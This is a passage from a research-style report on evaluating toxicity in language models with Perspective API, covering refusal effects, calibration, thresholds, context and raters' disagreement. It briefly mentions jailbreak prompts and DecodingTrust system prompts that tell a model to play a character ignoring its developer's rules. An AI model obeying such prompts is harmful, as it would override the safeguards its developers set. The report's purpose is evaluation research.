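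To test whether Perspective gives texts lower scores just for being long, the researchers repeated each short insult 25 times and scored the result. The scores rose slightly, so length alone does not explain the decline. The longer answers were probably milder or more diluted.

Very short output can make a weak model look safe. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, bloomz-560m had the lowest overall toxicity of the multilingual models, but it wrote only 96 characters per generation on average, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper suggests that bloomz-560m's low scores might come from short, poor completions. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, a 2022 study, found that length and temperature could change the direction of a measured bias as well as its size.

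A fixed token limit also ends many texts mid-sentence, and some mid-word. If the limit falls after the first three letters of "assessment", the classifier receives a text that ends in a swear word. Evaluators can trim each text back to its last complete word or let the model finish the sentence. The rule should be the same for every model, since models divide words into tokens differently and a 20-token limit cuts off their texts at different points.

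### System prompts, personas and refusals

Chat models usually receive a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer or operator that precedes the user's message. In an evaluation, the system prompt can be neutral, forbid toxic language or encourage it, and each choice measures something different. Operators should test with the system prompt their service uses. DecodingTrust includes 33 system prompts, some of which tell the model to play a character that ignores its developer's rules.

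Assigning a persona is a milder form of the same intervention. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that some personas raised ChatGPT's toxicity up to sixfold. Zhang and colleagues found much smaller effects with GPT-4, and the request made more difference than the persona. When they asked for insults, the mean score was 0.54 without a persona, 0.58 with film and television characters known for foul language, and 0.39 with randomly chosen roles.

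Refusals complicate these comparisons. A reply such as "I can't help with that" gets a low toxicity score, so a model that often refuses has a low expected toxicity even if its other answers are highly toxic. In Zhang and colleagues' test with 20 requests for insults, the mean score was 0.334 for GPT-3.5 and 0.478 for GPT-4. They attribute the difference mainly to refusals, since GPT-3.5 answered 86% of the time and GPT-4 always answered. But even if every refusal scored zero, GPT-3.5's answers would average only 0.39, still well below GPT-4's mean. Refusals can therefore explain most of the gap only if GPT-3.5 tended to refuse the requests that drew GPT-4's most toxic answers.

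The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the refusal rate, the mean score over all replies, and the mean score excluding refusals. The first mean describes what users receive, and the second describes what the model writes when it complies. *MLA-Trust* (2025), which tests models that operate apps on a user's behalf, reports refusals and toxicity separately. In a task that asked for hostile messages, GPT-4 Turbo refused 51% of the time and had a toxicity score of 0.21, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 53% of the time and scored 0.22. Some open models, including Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL, rarely refused and scored above 0.75.

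### Prompt sets for chat models and other languages

GPT-2 was built to continue text, so half a sentence from a web page is a natural input for it, but few people write to a chatbot that way. Zhang and colleagues therefore used instructions instead. Of GPT-4's 52,002 answers, only 13, or one in 4,000, scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Some of the 13 responded to requests for abuse, such as a request for an aggressive conversation between two people. Others were harmless answers about offensive words, such as an answer to "Suggest a word to replace stupid."

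Ordinary instructions produce so few toxic answers that a set of them must be very large to reveal much about how models differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote their 20 requests for insults. GPT-4 answered these every time and refused only when they asked for insults about an identifiable group, such as gay people. Mean scores for the same model were 0.027 on everyday instructions and 0.478 on deliberate requests for abuse, so neither figure can be used in place of the other.

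PolygloToxicityPrompts extends the approach of RealToxicityPrompts to 17 languages, with 25,000 prompts in each. It splits whole documents instead of sentences, so the prompts average about 400 tokens. Nine of the languages had so few toxic documents that the dataset also includes machine translations, which make up about 17% of the total. The paper tests 62 models on a subset of 5,000 prompts per language, with 10 generations of up to 512 tokens for each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. As in RealToxicityPrompts, the prompts are sampled evenly from four ranges of toxicity scores, so the averages are for a much more toxic mix of prompts than in normal use.

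On these prompts, mean scores ranged from 0.078 for Llama-2-13b-chat to 0.328 for Pythia-6.9b, which was not trained to follow instructions. Among the Pythia models, which differ in size but share training data, toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. The three multilingual model families in the study were generally more toxic in languages with less available text.

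The choice of prompt set can considerably change a model's result. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports the attack success rate, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe answer, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. In English, the rate was 2.3% on RTP-LX, a multilingual set based on RealToxicityPrompts, and 4.8% on PolygloToxicityPrompts. In German, the rates were 3.9% and 5.8%, respectively.

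Differences between languages may also come from the scoring. When Zhang and colleagues translated their requests for insults into German, GPT-4's answers had a mean Perspective score of 0.60, compared with 0.41 in English. After they translated the German answers into English and put the English ones through the same step, the means were 0.40 for the German answers and 0.39 for the English ones. Either the translation softened the German insults, or Perspective had scored them too high.

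### Toxicity in recent models

Training models to follow instructions has greatly reduced toxicity on non-toxic prompts but reduced it much less on toxic ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* compares base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions their developers trained to follow instructions. It uses toxic and non-toxic prompts from DecodingTrust and scores the output with Perspective.

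| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages make sense as the share of prompts with at least one toxic generation. The study describes them as average scores, but the percentage for the base version of Llama on toxic prompts is higher than its expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, and an average score cannot exceed the average of the highest scores. On non-toxic prompts, instruction tuning reduced the share by a factor of about eight for Llama and nearly five for Mistral. On toxic prompts, it reduced the share by only about a third for Llama and a fifth for Mistral.

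Later training can undo part of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained further in step-by-step reasoning. They used the roughly 1,200 toxic prompts from DecodingTrust and scored only the final answers, not the reasoning before them. Some reasoning models had learned from written-out solutions, and others from rewards for good reasoning, through a method called GRPO.

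| Models | Expected toxicity, neutral system prompt | Expected toxicity, system prompt forbidding toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Trained with rewards (GRPO) | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Trained on written-out solutions | 41.9% | 40.9% |

Explicitly banning toxic language made almost no difference for the models trained on written-out solutions. This result covers only toxic prompts, so it does not show that these models would insult people who ask ordinary questions.

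A model's toxicity seems to depend less on whether it is open or proprietary than on how its developer trained it. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports average Perspective scores for answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to break its safety rules, and finds no substantial difference between the two groups. Toxicity figures are scarce for the most capable proprietary models. Kini and colleagues checked developers' own reports on models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no toxicity evaluation in any of them. The reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did cover safety and bias, but the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests does not measure how often it is rude.

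## Scoring the text with Perspective API

To score a generation, the evaluator sends Perspective the text and an attribute name, such as toxicity, and gets back a score from 0 to 1. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9. Researchers disagree about what the score means, and the disagreement matters most when toxic text is rare, as it is in most chatbot output.

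### The comments behind the score

Gehman and colleagues say that Perspective's training comments are proprietary and come from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), the developers labeled each comment with the share of crowd workers who rated it toxic, so a comment that six of ten raters call toxic gets a label of 0.6.

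During training, the network's prediction *p* for a comment with label *y* has an error of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

For a label of 0.6, this error is smallest when *p* is 0.6. If similar comments have different labels, the best prediction is their average. The network therefore learns to predict what fraction of people would object to a comment, but not how strongly.

Later training data came from texts that users had sent to Perspective without opting out of data storage. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes 38 million labelled records, mostly in English, based on such texts. Some of those users were researchers scoring language models, so the training data may include model output as well as human comments.

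### From word patterns to bytes

The model that Gehman and colleagues used in 2020 was a convolutional network. It slides small filters along the text, each of which responds to a pattern of a few neighbouring words, and combines the strongest responses into a score. They report an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.97 if every score were halved. A high AUC is therefore not evidence that a comment with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic.

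Networks that rely on a fixed vocabulary have trouble with misspellings. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) reports that changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered the score of a sentence about climate change, originally 84%. Lees and colleagues' model instead reads the text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters (one byte for an English letter). It processes a text in four steps:

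1. At each position, it forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes.
2. It gives each block a weight and combines the blocks into a weighted sum, so it learns for itself which groups of letters belong together.
3. It merges neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to a transformer, the type of network that language models also use.
4. A final layer turns the transformer's output into a toxicity score and can add scores for subtypes such as obscenity.

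Lees and colleagues trained the new model to fill gaps in text before training it on toxicity labels. Half of the gap-filling text came from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and half from web pages in many languages. They also tested the model on comments in which they had replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "@" for "a". The new model ranked these comments by toxicity better than the old one did at every level of replacement.

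Jigsaw launched the new model on 9 December 2021, but only for ten additional languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Dutch. English and the other existing languages kept their old models at first, though Lees and colleagues planned to move them to the new one over time. A paper that scored English text in early 2022 may therefore have used the old model. The two models ranked English comments about equally well, with an AUC of 0.974 for the old model and 0.977 for the new one, but individual scores could still differ. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw also retrained its models without publishing version numbers.

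### What a score of 0.7 means

Many researchers follow Jigsaw in interpreting the score as the share of readers who would find a text toxic. For example, *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would perceive a comment as toxic. But Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) write in *Toxic Bias* that the score has no meaning "in absolute terms".

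Researchers disagree about whether Perspective API's scores are calibrated. Gehman and colleagues say the developers calibrated the model with isotonic regression, so the score is a meaningful probability of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also call the scores calibrated. Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated, because Jigsaw's documentation describes normalizing them on a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

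Isotonic regression sorts labelled texts by the network's raw output and replaces each output with the share of toxic texts among those with similar outputs. It adjusts these shares so that a higher output never gets a lower score. If half the labelled texts are toxic, a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the texts with this score in that set are toxic. The scores are therefore calibrated for an evenly split set, but not for any collection with a different share of toxic text.

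Suppose that 7% of toxic texts and 3% of non-toxic texts score about 0.7. In a set of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic texts, 350 toxic and 150 non-toxic texts get this score, so 70% of the texts with this score are toxic. Now suppose that a chatbot writes 10,000 texts, of which only 100 are toxic. Seven of the 100 toxic texts and 297 of the 9,900 non-toxic texts score about 0.7, so only about 2.3% (7/304) of the texts with this score are toxic.

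In general, for a score *s* normalized on an even split and a true share of toxic texts π,

*p*(toxic | *s*) = *s*π / [*s*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)]

| Score | Probability if 50% of texts are toxic | If 10% are toxic | If 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

If 1% of texts are toxic, a text needs a score of 0.99 before it is as likely to be toxic as not.

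Comparisons with human ratings suggest that the scores are indeed too high on ordinary comments. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), crowd workers labelled fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) groups comments into bands by score and finds more benign than toxic comments in every band except the highest, where the numbers were about equal. By the formula, a comment with a score of 0.95 would have a 50% chance of being toxic if 5% of all comments were toxic. But the 2021 study counted a comment as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", and this strict standard could also explain part of the gap between the scores and the human ratings.

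The formula assumes that toxic texts in the new collection have the same distribution of scores as toxic texts in the balanced set, and likewise for non-toxic texts. This may not hold, because insults from a language model may differ from insults in a comment section, so the 0.023 only illustrates the size of the effect. To correct real scores, an evaluator needs human labels for a sample of the model's own output.

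Even on a balanced set, a score of 0.7 is ambiguous. Of ten texts with this score, seven might offend every reader and three might offend nobody, or each of the ten might offend 70% of readers. In both cases, an average of 70% of readers object to a text. But if a text counts as toxic when most readers object, seven texts are toxic in the first case and all ten in the second.

### What happens to the average

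If raw scores are too high for a collection where toxicity is rare, their mean is too high as an estimate of how much of it is toxic. Take scores that are correctly calibrated on an even split, with a mean of 0.85 for toxic texts and 0.15 for non-toxic ones. For a model with a true toxic rate of 1%, the mean score is

0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.157

If the toxic rate doubles to 2%, the mean rises only to 0.164. Reading these means as toxic rates would overestimate the first model's rate almost sixteenfold and make the two models look nearly equal, even though one is toxic twice as often as the other. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* found that treating raw Perspective scores as probabilities also overestimated toxic content on Reddit, YouTube and Twitter "by very large margins".

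Harmless texts often score well below 0.15. Among the tweets that Nogara and colleagues collected from non-German-speaking European countries, the median was 0.023. But nearly all texts are harmless, so their low scores can still make up most of the mean. In Zhang and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on everyday instructions, the mean was 0.027, and the 13 answers that scored above 0.5 contributed at most 13/52,002, or 0.00025, to it. More than 99% of the mean therefore came from answers that a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would label non-toxic.

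A difference between two low mean scores may reflect topic, style or language instead of abuse. Nogara and colleagues scored German tweets about Covid vaccines and English translations of them. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A gap of that size can arise without any change in the number of insults, because a median depends on typical texts.

Counting texts above a threshold removes this background, but the result then depends on the threshold. An evaluator can report both the mean and the share of texts above the threshold, along with the median or a histogram. If two models have different means but the same share of high-scoring texts, the difference comes from the low scores.

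### Choosing an attribute

The general toxicity score also responds to friendly swearing. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83 in the 2021 study, although none of the raters found it toxic. The severe toxicity attribute is meant to be less sensitive to such language. A guide from Discourse, a maker of forum software, gives the example of an affectionate message with a swear word, which its plugin would flag with the standard model but not the severe one. The two attributes could lead to quite different conclusions about a language model that often swears in a friendly way.

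The scores for insults, threats and the other attributes need not add up to 1, since one sentence can be both an insult and a threat. Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for defining each attribute in a single sentence and leaving its relation to toxicity unclear. That is a reason not to average the scores. Nogara and colleagues cite a study of German tweets that used the mean of five attributes, including toxicity, insult and profanity. A swear word can raise several of the five scores at once, while a politely worded threat may raise few of them, and the mean is not the probability of anything in particular.

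An evaluator who cares about threats should therefore report the threat score separately. Perspective also offers experimental attributes in English, but its documentation advises against using them professionally, according to *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024).

### Choosing a threshold

Jigsaw seems to have recommended a higher threshold than the 0.5 common in research on language models. *The Constant in HATE* (2024), a study of toxicity on Reddit, uses 0.75 and attributes the figure to the API's documentation. Nogara and colleagues report that studies of social media usually use thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) reports that several studies used a threshold of 0.8 for severe toxicity to select especially toxic texts.

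When scores are normalized on an even split of toxic and non-toxic texts, 0.5 is the score at which a text becomes more likely toxic than not only if half of the texts being scored are toxic. If 10% are toxic, that point is 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no special status for a model that is rarely toxic. A threshold of 0.9 isn't right for every measurement either, since a high threshold misses more toxic texts.

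The choice can change which of two models looks worse. The scores below are invented, with five generations from each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.05, 0.10, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Share at 0.5 or more | 60% | 40% |
| Share at 0.75 or more | 0% | 40% |
| Mean score | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mean after adjusting for 10% toxic texts | 0.09 | 0.17 |

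Model A looks worse at a threshold of 0.5, but model B looks worse at 0.75. Their raw means are almost equal. The last row shows the means after adjusting each score with the formula, assuming that 10% of such texts are toxic. Model B's mean is then nearly twice model A's. The adjustment lowers middling scores much more than high ones, so it changes how the models compare as well as lowering their means.

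This kind of reversal happens only when one model has more middling scores and the other has more high ones. An evaluator can check for it by calculating the toxic rate at several thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If one model has the higher rate at all of them, the ranking doesn't depend on which of these thresholds the evaluator picks. If the order changes, the models differ in the kind of text they produce, and a single ranking would hide this. An evaluator who needs one threshold for the main result should choose it before seeing the scores, because otherwise it is easy to pick one that favours a particular model.

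### Scoring the generation with or without its prompt

The formula for expected toxicity uses *p*(toxic | *x*, *c*), which depends on both the prompt *c* and the text *x*, but most evaluations score the text without the prompt. In the standard procedure for RealToxicityPrompts, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it, evaluators send only the continuations to Perspective. They therefore estimate *p*(toxic | *x*), which is the same whatever prompt the text follows.

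Scoring the model's text without the prompt misses replies that are offensive only in context. It can also split an insult in two. If a prompt ends with "people like you are a waste of" and the model adds "space", the classifier receives one harmless word.

Scoring the prompt and the generation as one text would give the classifier the context, but the score would then include the prompt's own toxicity. If a user asks "Is my brother stupid?", the reply "No, he is just tired" could score high because the question contains the word "stupid". In RealToxicityPrompts, about 22% of the prompts score at least 0.5 by themselves. Many of these would push all 25 combined texts over the threshold, so the toxicity probability would largely depend on the prompts in the test set. A model that tried to calm an abusive user could get the same score as one that responded with more abuse.

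It is also unclear whether a classifier can make good use of context. Jigsaw's *Research* summarizes a study in which seeing the previous comment changed a significant share of people's toxicity labels, with some comments rated more toxic and others less. Giving classifiers the same context did not make them more accurate. Perspective takes a single short text, and Hartmann and colleagues object that it has no information about who is speaking to whom.

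Scoring only the generation is safer for most model comparisons, because it keeps the toxicity of the prompts, which are the same for all models, out of the result. An evaluator can then score a sample both with and without the prompts and have people read the exchanges where only one of the two scores is above the threshold. This check matters more for chatbots, which may answer with just yes or no, than for models that write several sentences.

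### Texts longer than 501 characters

Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2023 study of a cybercrime forum, report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. They note that the published documentation does not mention this limit. It is close to the 512-byte maximum that Lees and colleagues used in training. If the limit is in bytes, it is stricter for non-Latin scripts. A Russian letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three, so 512 bytes hold about 256 Russian letters or 170 Chinese characters.

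The limit hardly matters for the 20-token continuations used in 2020, which usually run to about 100 characters. But a 300-word answer from a chatbot has around 1,800 characters, and Perspective would score little more than the first quarter. Chatbots often open with a polite sentence or two, so the score could miss abuse that comes later.

This may also affect Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's insults scored lower when they asked for 500 words. If the limit applied, Perspective scored only about the first sixth of each of those answers, and the worst insults may have come later. Their check with repeated insults can't rule this out, because Perspective would have scored only the first few copies.

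To score a whole answer, the evaluator can split it at sentence boundaries into pieces of fewer than 500 characters, score each piece, and combine the scores. If nine pieces of an answer score 0.02 and a tenth scores 0.90, the mean is 0.11 and the maximum is 0.90. The maximum is the better choice if one abusive passage is enough to make the answer toxic, but it rises with length, just as expected maximum toxicity rises with *k*. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 2% of harmless answers with one piece but 18% of those with ten. A model that writes long answers would then look more toxic than one that writes short answers, even if neither produced anything toxic. Reporting both the share of pieces flagged and the share of answers with at least one flagged piece makes the effect of length visible.

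## What the definition of toxicity includes and leaves out

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. Both conditions depend on the reader, and a comment can meet one without the other. Critics therefore doubt that the definition describes anything a classifier could measure.

### Both conditions or either one

The public definition requires a toxic comment to meet both conditions, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labelled Perspective's training comments were told to accept either one. Under that looser rule, "Happy birthday, you absolute muppet" could count as toxic because it is rude, although nobody would leave over it. "With respect, women rarely have much to add on this subject" could count because it might make women leave, even though its wording is polite.

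The instructions may not have been that loose. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition behind Detoxify, a free classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, and that definition also combines the two conditions. But it refers to comments likely to make "you" leave, while the public definition refers to people in general. A Christian rater might stay in a discussion after a slur against Muslims and still expect Muslim readers to leave. Two raters who agree about the comment could therefore give it opposite labels if one answers for herself and the other for the people it insults.

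### Whether toxic text drives people away

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested how toxic text affects behaviour. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, who installed a browser extension that recorded their activity. After two weeks, the extension started hiding every text with a Detoxify score above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group of users for six weeks. It hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, and the text this group saw had an average toxicity score 73% lower than the text the control group saw.

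When the extension hid toxic text, people spent 1.3 minutes less per day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%. They should have stayed longer if toxic text drove people away. They also spent 1.8 minutes more per day on related websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Hartmann and colleagues cite the field experiment as evidence against Jigsaw's premise, along with a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter produce larger and deeper reply trees than others.

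This evidence refutes the idea that toxic text makes people in general disengage. It is weaker evidence against the definition's claim, which is about leaving a discussion rather than a website. Someone can leave a hostile thread but stay on the site, and two people trading insults can produce a long chain of replies after everyone else has left. The experiment also recruited people who were still using these platforms, so it excluded anyone whom abuse had already driven away. Jigsaw's developers had those people in mind after meeting targets of Gamergate.

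People may also stay without liking what they read. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked their survey respondents how much money they would want to read similar posts again. Respondents seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but profanity made no significant difference. They also found the profane post more entertaining than a similar, less toxic one. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a re-ranked feed showed users fewer toxic posts and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. That feed also demoted very frequent posters and promoted constructive dialogue, so the result does not isolate the effect of toxicity.

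The people who label training comments guess whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion, without observing whether anyone does. The classifier learns to predict these guesses. A toxicity score can therefore be a good estimate of how people judge a text even if they are wrong about its effects, but it does not predict how many users a rude chatbot would lose.

### How raters' beliefs change the labels

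If toxicity is a judgement, it can depend on who is judging. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The participants also answered questions about their beliefs and identity.

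For the prejudiced posts, these answers correlated with the ratings as follows, where 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

| Rater's attitude | Correlation with "offensive" | Correlation with "racist" |
|---|---|---|
| Holds racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |

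The raters' race mattered less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The political difference reversed for swearing, which conservatives found slightly more offensive than liberals did (a correlation of 0.17).

Because the first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, Sap and colleagues repeated it with 571 posts and 173 raters, six per post. Raters with racist beliefs again found the prejudiced posts less offensive, but the association was much weaker. In a pilot comparison, Perspective's scores for these posts correlated better with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the raters were judging offensiveness and racism, not toxicity as Jigsaw defines it.

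Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) later asked about toxicity directly in *ModelCitizens*, collecting about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, except in posts about Asians, where the reverse was more common.

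With so few raters per post, chance alone produces many such disagreements. If every rater had a 30% chance of calling a post toxic, two panels of three raters would reach different majority decisions 34% of the time. The ratings of members and outsiders also had significantly different distributions, which is better evidence of a real difference between the groups.

Even within a demographic group, people differ a great deal. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.27 for a large set of toxicity ratings and 0.24 for a set of safety ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Demographics helped predict the toxicity ratings but helped little with the safety ratings. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, setting a separate threshold for each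 demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while a separate threshold for each person improved it by 86%.

### What an average of raters hides

Because classifiers learn from merged ratings, a score of 0.5 can mean either that individual raters are unsure or that they disagree with each other. Each rater might go either way on a curt remark such as "That's a lazy argument", while a joke about a religion may seem plainly toxic to some raters and plainly harmless to others. In the invented example below, half of group A and half of group B call the curt remark toxic, but 90% of group A and 10% of group B call the joke toxic.

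| Share of raters from group A | Score of the curt remark | Score of the joke |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Unlike the remark's score, the joke's score depends on which raters the developers recruited. With an even mix of raters, a model that made only such jokes would have the same expected toxicity as one that made only curt remarks, even though nearly everyone in group A would object to every joke.

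Raters often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers label just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, then examined apparent disagreements and found that many were defensible readings of the same comment. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech data sets, finds that most discard this information by merging the ratings into one label, 48 of them by simple majority, and that nine drop the texts on which raters disagreed. Dropping those texts improves a classifier's test results because it removes the hardest cases. More than half of the data sets also give no information on the raters' demographics, so nobody can check which groups the labels represent.

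### Speaker, target and setting

One post in *ModelCitizens* recommends keeping "them from coming here in the first place", without identifying "them". The sentence is harmless as an answer to a question about wasps in the kitchen, but hostile as an answer to one about immigrants. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give it the same score in both cases.

Hartmann and colleagues object more generally that toxicity can't be a property of the text alone, because what a sentence means depends on who is speaking, to whom, about whom and under which community's norms. Yang and colleagues call toxicity "inherent", but they mean only that judging a text requires no comparison between groups, which doesn't answer this objection.

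Vargiu, Nai and Garzia take the objection furthest in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, where they argue that incivility exists only as a perception. To test what shapes that perception, they showed 1,884 Americans tweets by fictional politicians that ended in an insult or in ridicule, such as "Idiots, the lot of them!" They varied who the politician was and what the campaign was like, and respondents rated each attack's incivility from 0 to 100. Attacks by politicians from the respondent's own party scored 2.7 points lower than attacks by politicians whose party was undisclosed, and attacks by politicians from the other party scored 3.9 points higher.

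The speaker therefore matters, but the effect is small compared with the average rating of 56. None of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses was supported, and two effects went the opposite way. For instance, they expected people to tolerate insults more in a campaign already full of them, but people tolerated them less. The experiment supports a weaker claim than its title makes, because changing the speaker did not make an insult civil.

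Context probably matters more for ambiguous text than for open insults. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write comments to go before and after each post, in one harmful and one benign version, and asked people to rate the posts again. Some posts about Muslims, women and Black people changed from non-toxic to toxic, while posts about the other groups tended to change from toxic to non-toxic. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, people judged more comments toxic when they could see the context. It is harder to say how often labels change in real conversations, because the contexts in *ModelCitizens* were artificial and half were harmful by design.

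### Fixing an audience and a context

Defenders of the measurement can accept all this and still reply that toxicity is measurable once the audience and the context are fixed. For a text *x*, a context *k* and an audience *A*:

toxicity(*x*; *k*, *A*) = share of *A* who judge *x* toxic when they see it in *k*

For example, *A* could be the adult customers of a bank and *k* the full exchange between a customer and the bank's chatbot. The share then has a definite value, which researchers can estimate by polling a random sample of customers. Disagreement among customers moves the share closer to a half but doesn't make it less definite. The question has to be fixed too, because "Is this rude?", "Would you leave?" and "Would the person it describes leave?" can have different answers.

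Developers can also reduce disagreement by giving all raters a detailed rule to apply. *Web(er) of Hate* calls such guidelines prescriptive, as opposed to descriptive guidelines, which invite raters to give their own views. A single label per text makes sense under a prescriptive rule, but whoever wrote the rule then decides what counts as toxic.

Suvarna and colleagues tested classifiers against the judgments of people who belong to the group a post is about. Perspective matched these raters' labels on 58.6% of posts, and on 57.3% of the posts with added context. About 40% of the posts in the data set are toxic, so labeling every post harmless would be correct about 60% of the time. The researchers also trained one language model on three sets of labels. It matched group members' labels on 75.2% of posts after training on members' labels, 74.9% after training on everyone's, and 72.3% after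 training on outsiders'. The first two results differ by only two of the 669 test posts. This model therefore did somewhat worse when trained without group members' labels, but almost as well when their labels were mixed with outsiders'.

If the reply is right, neither a text nor a model has a single toxicity. The reply also leaves open whose judgement should count, which no survey can settle. If a slur insults 5% of a chatbot's users and only they object to it, it scores 0.05, the same as a remark that a random 5% of users dislike. An evaluator who thinks the slur is worse has to say so and report that group's judgement separately.

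The reply also doesn't fix the scores that researchers already have. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, and Perspective scores each text without its context. Each score therefore estimates how an unknown group of people would judge the text in isolation.

### What a low score does not rule out

Some harmful text gets a low score because the classifier makes a mistake, and some gets one because the definition of toxicity doesn't cover the harm. A better classifier would help only with the mistakes. Every reply in the invented examples below is polite.

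| Reply from a chatbot | Problem | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "She's Asian, so I'm sure she'll find the maths easy." | stereotype | yes, for readers who find it disrespectful and would leave |
| "You can stop taking insulin once your blood sugar is normal." | false and dangerous claim | no |
| Friendly, accurate instructions for building a bomb | help with violence | no |

Whether stereotypes count as toxic is disputed. Schouten and colleagues define toxic language more broadly than Jigsaw, as language that conveys hateful, derogatory or offensive ideas. They note that a writer can convey such ideas without toxic words, either by stating them plainly in neutral language or by saying one thing and implying another. They count praise for a group, such as "white people invented civilization", as toxic only if an expert would reject it as false, a test that Jigsaw's definition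 doesn't include.

Jigsaw's definition leaves out friendly wrong answers, even though a false claim could be called "unreasonable", because they give the user no reason to leave the conversation. It also leaves out bomb instructions given to someone who asked for them, since that person has even less reason to leave. A model could therefore improve its toxicity score by becoming more polite while its medical advice got worse. An evaluator needs separate tests for these harms, such as fact-checking by experts for medical advice and a count of refusals for dangerous requests.

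### Political incivility as a test case

Researchers have often used toxicity scores to measure other concepts, such as political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues summarize a study in which Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coders' judgements of political incivility in those tweets. At the best possible threshold, the F1 score was 0.33.

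F1 combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, and recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

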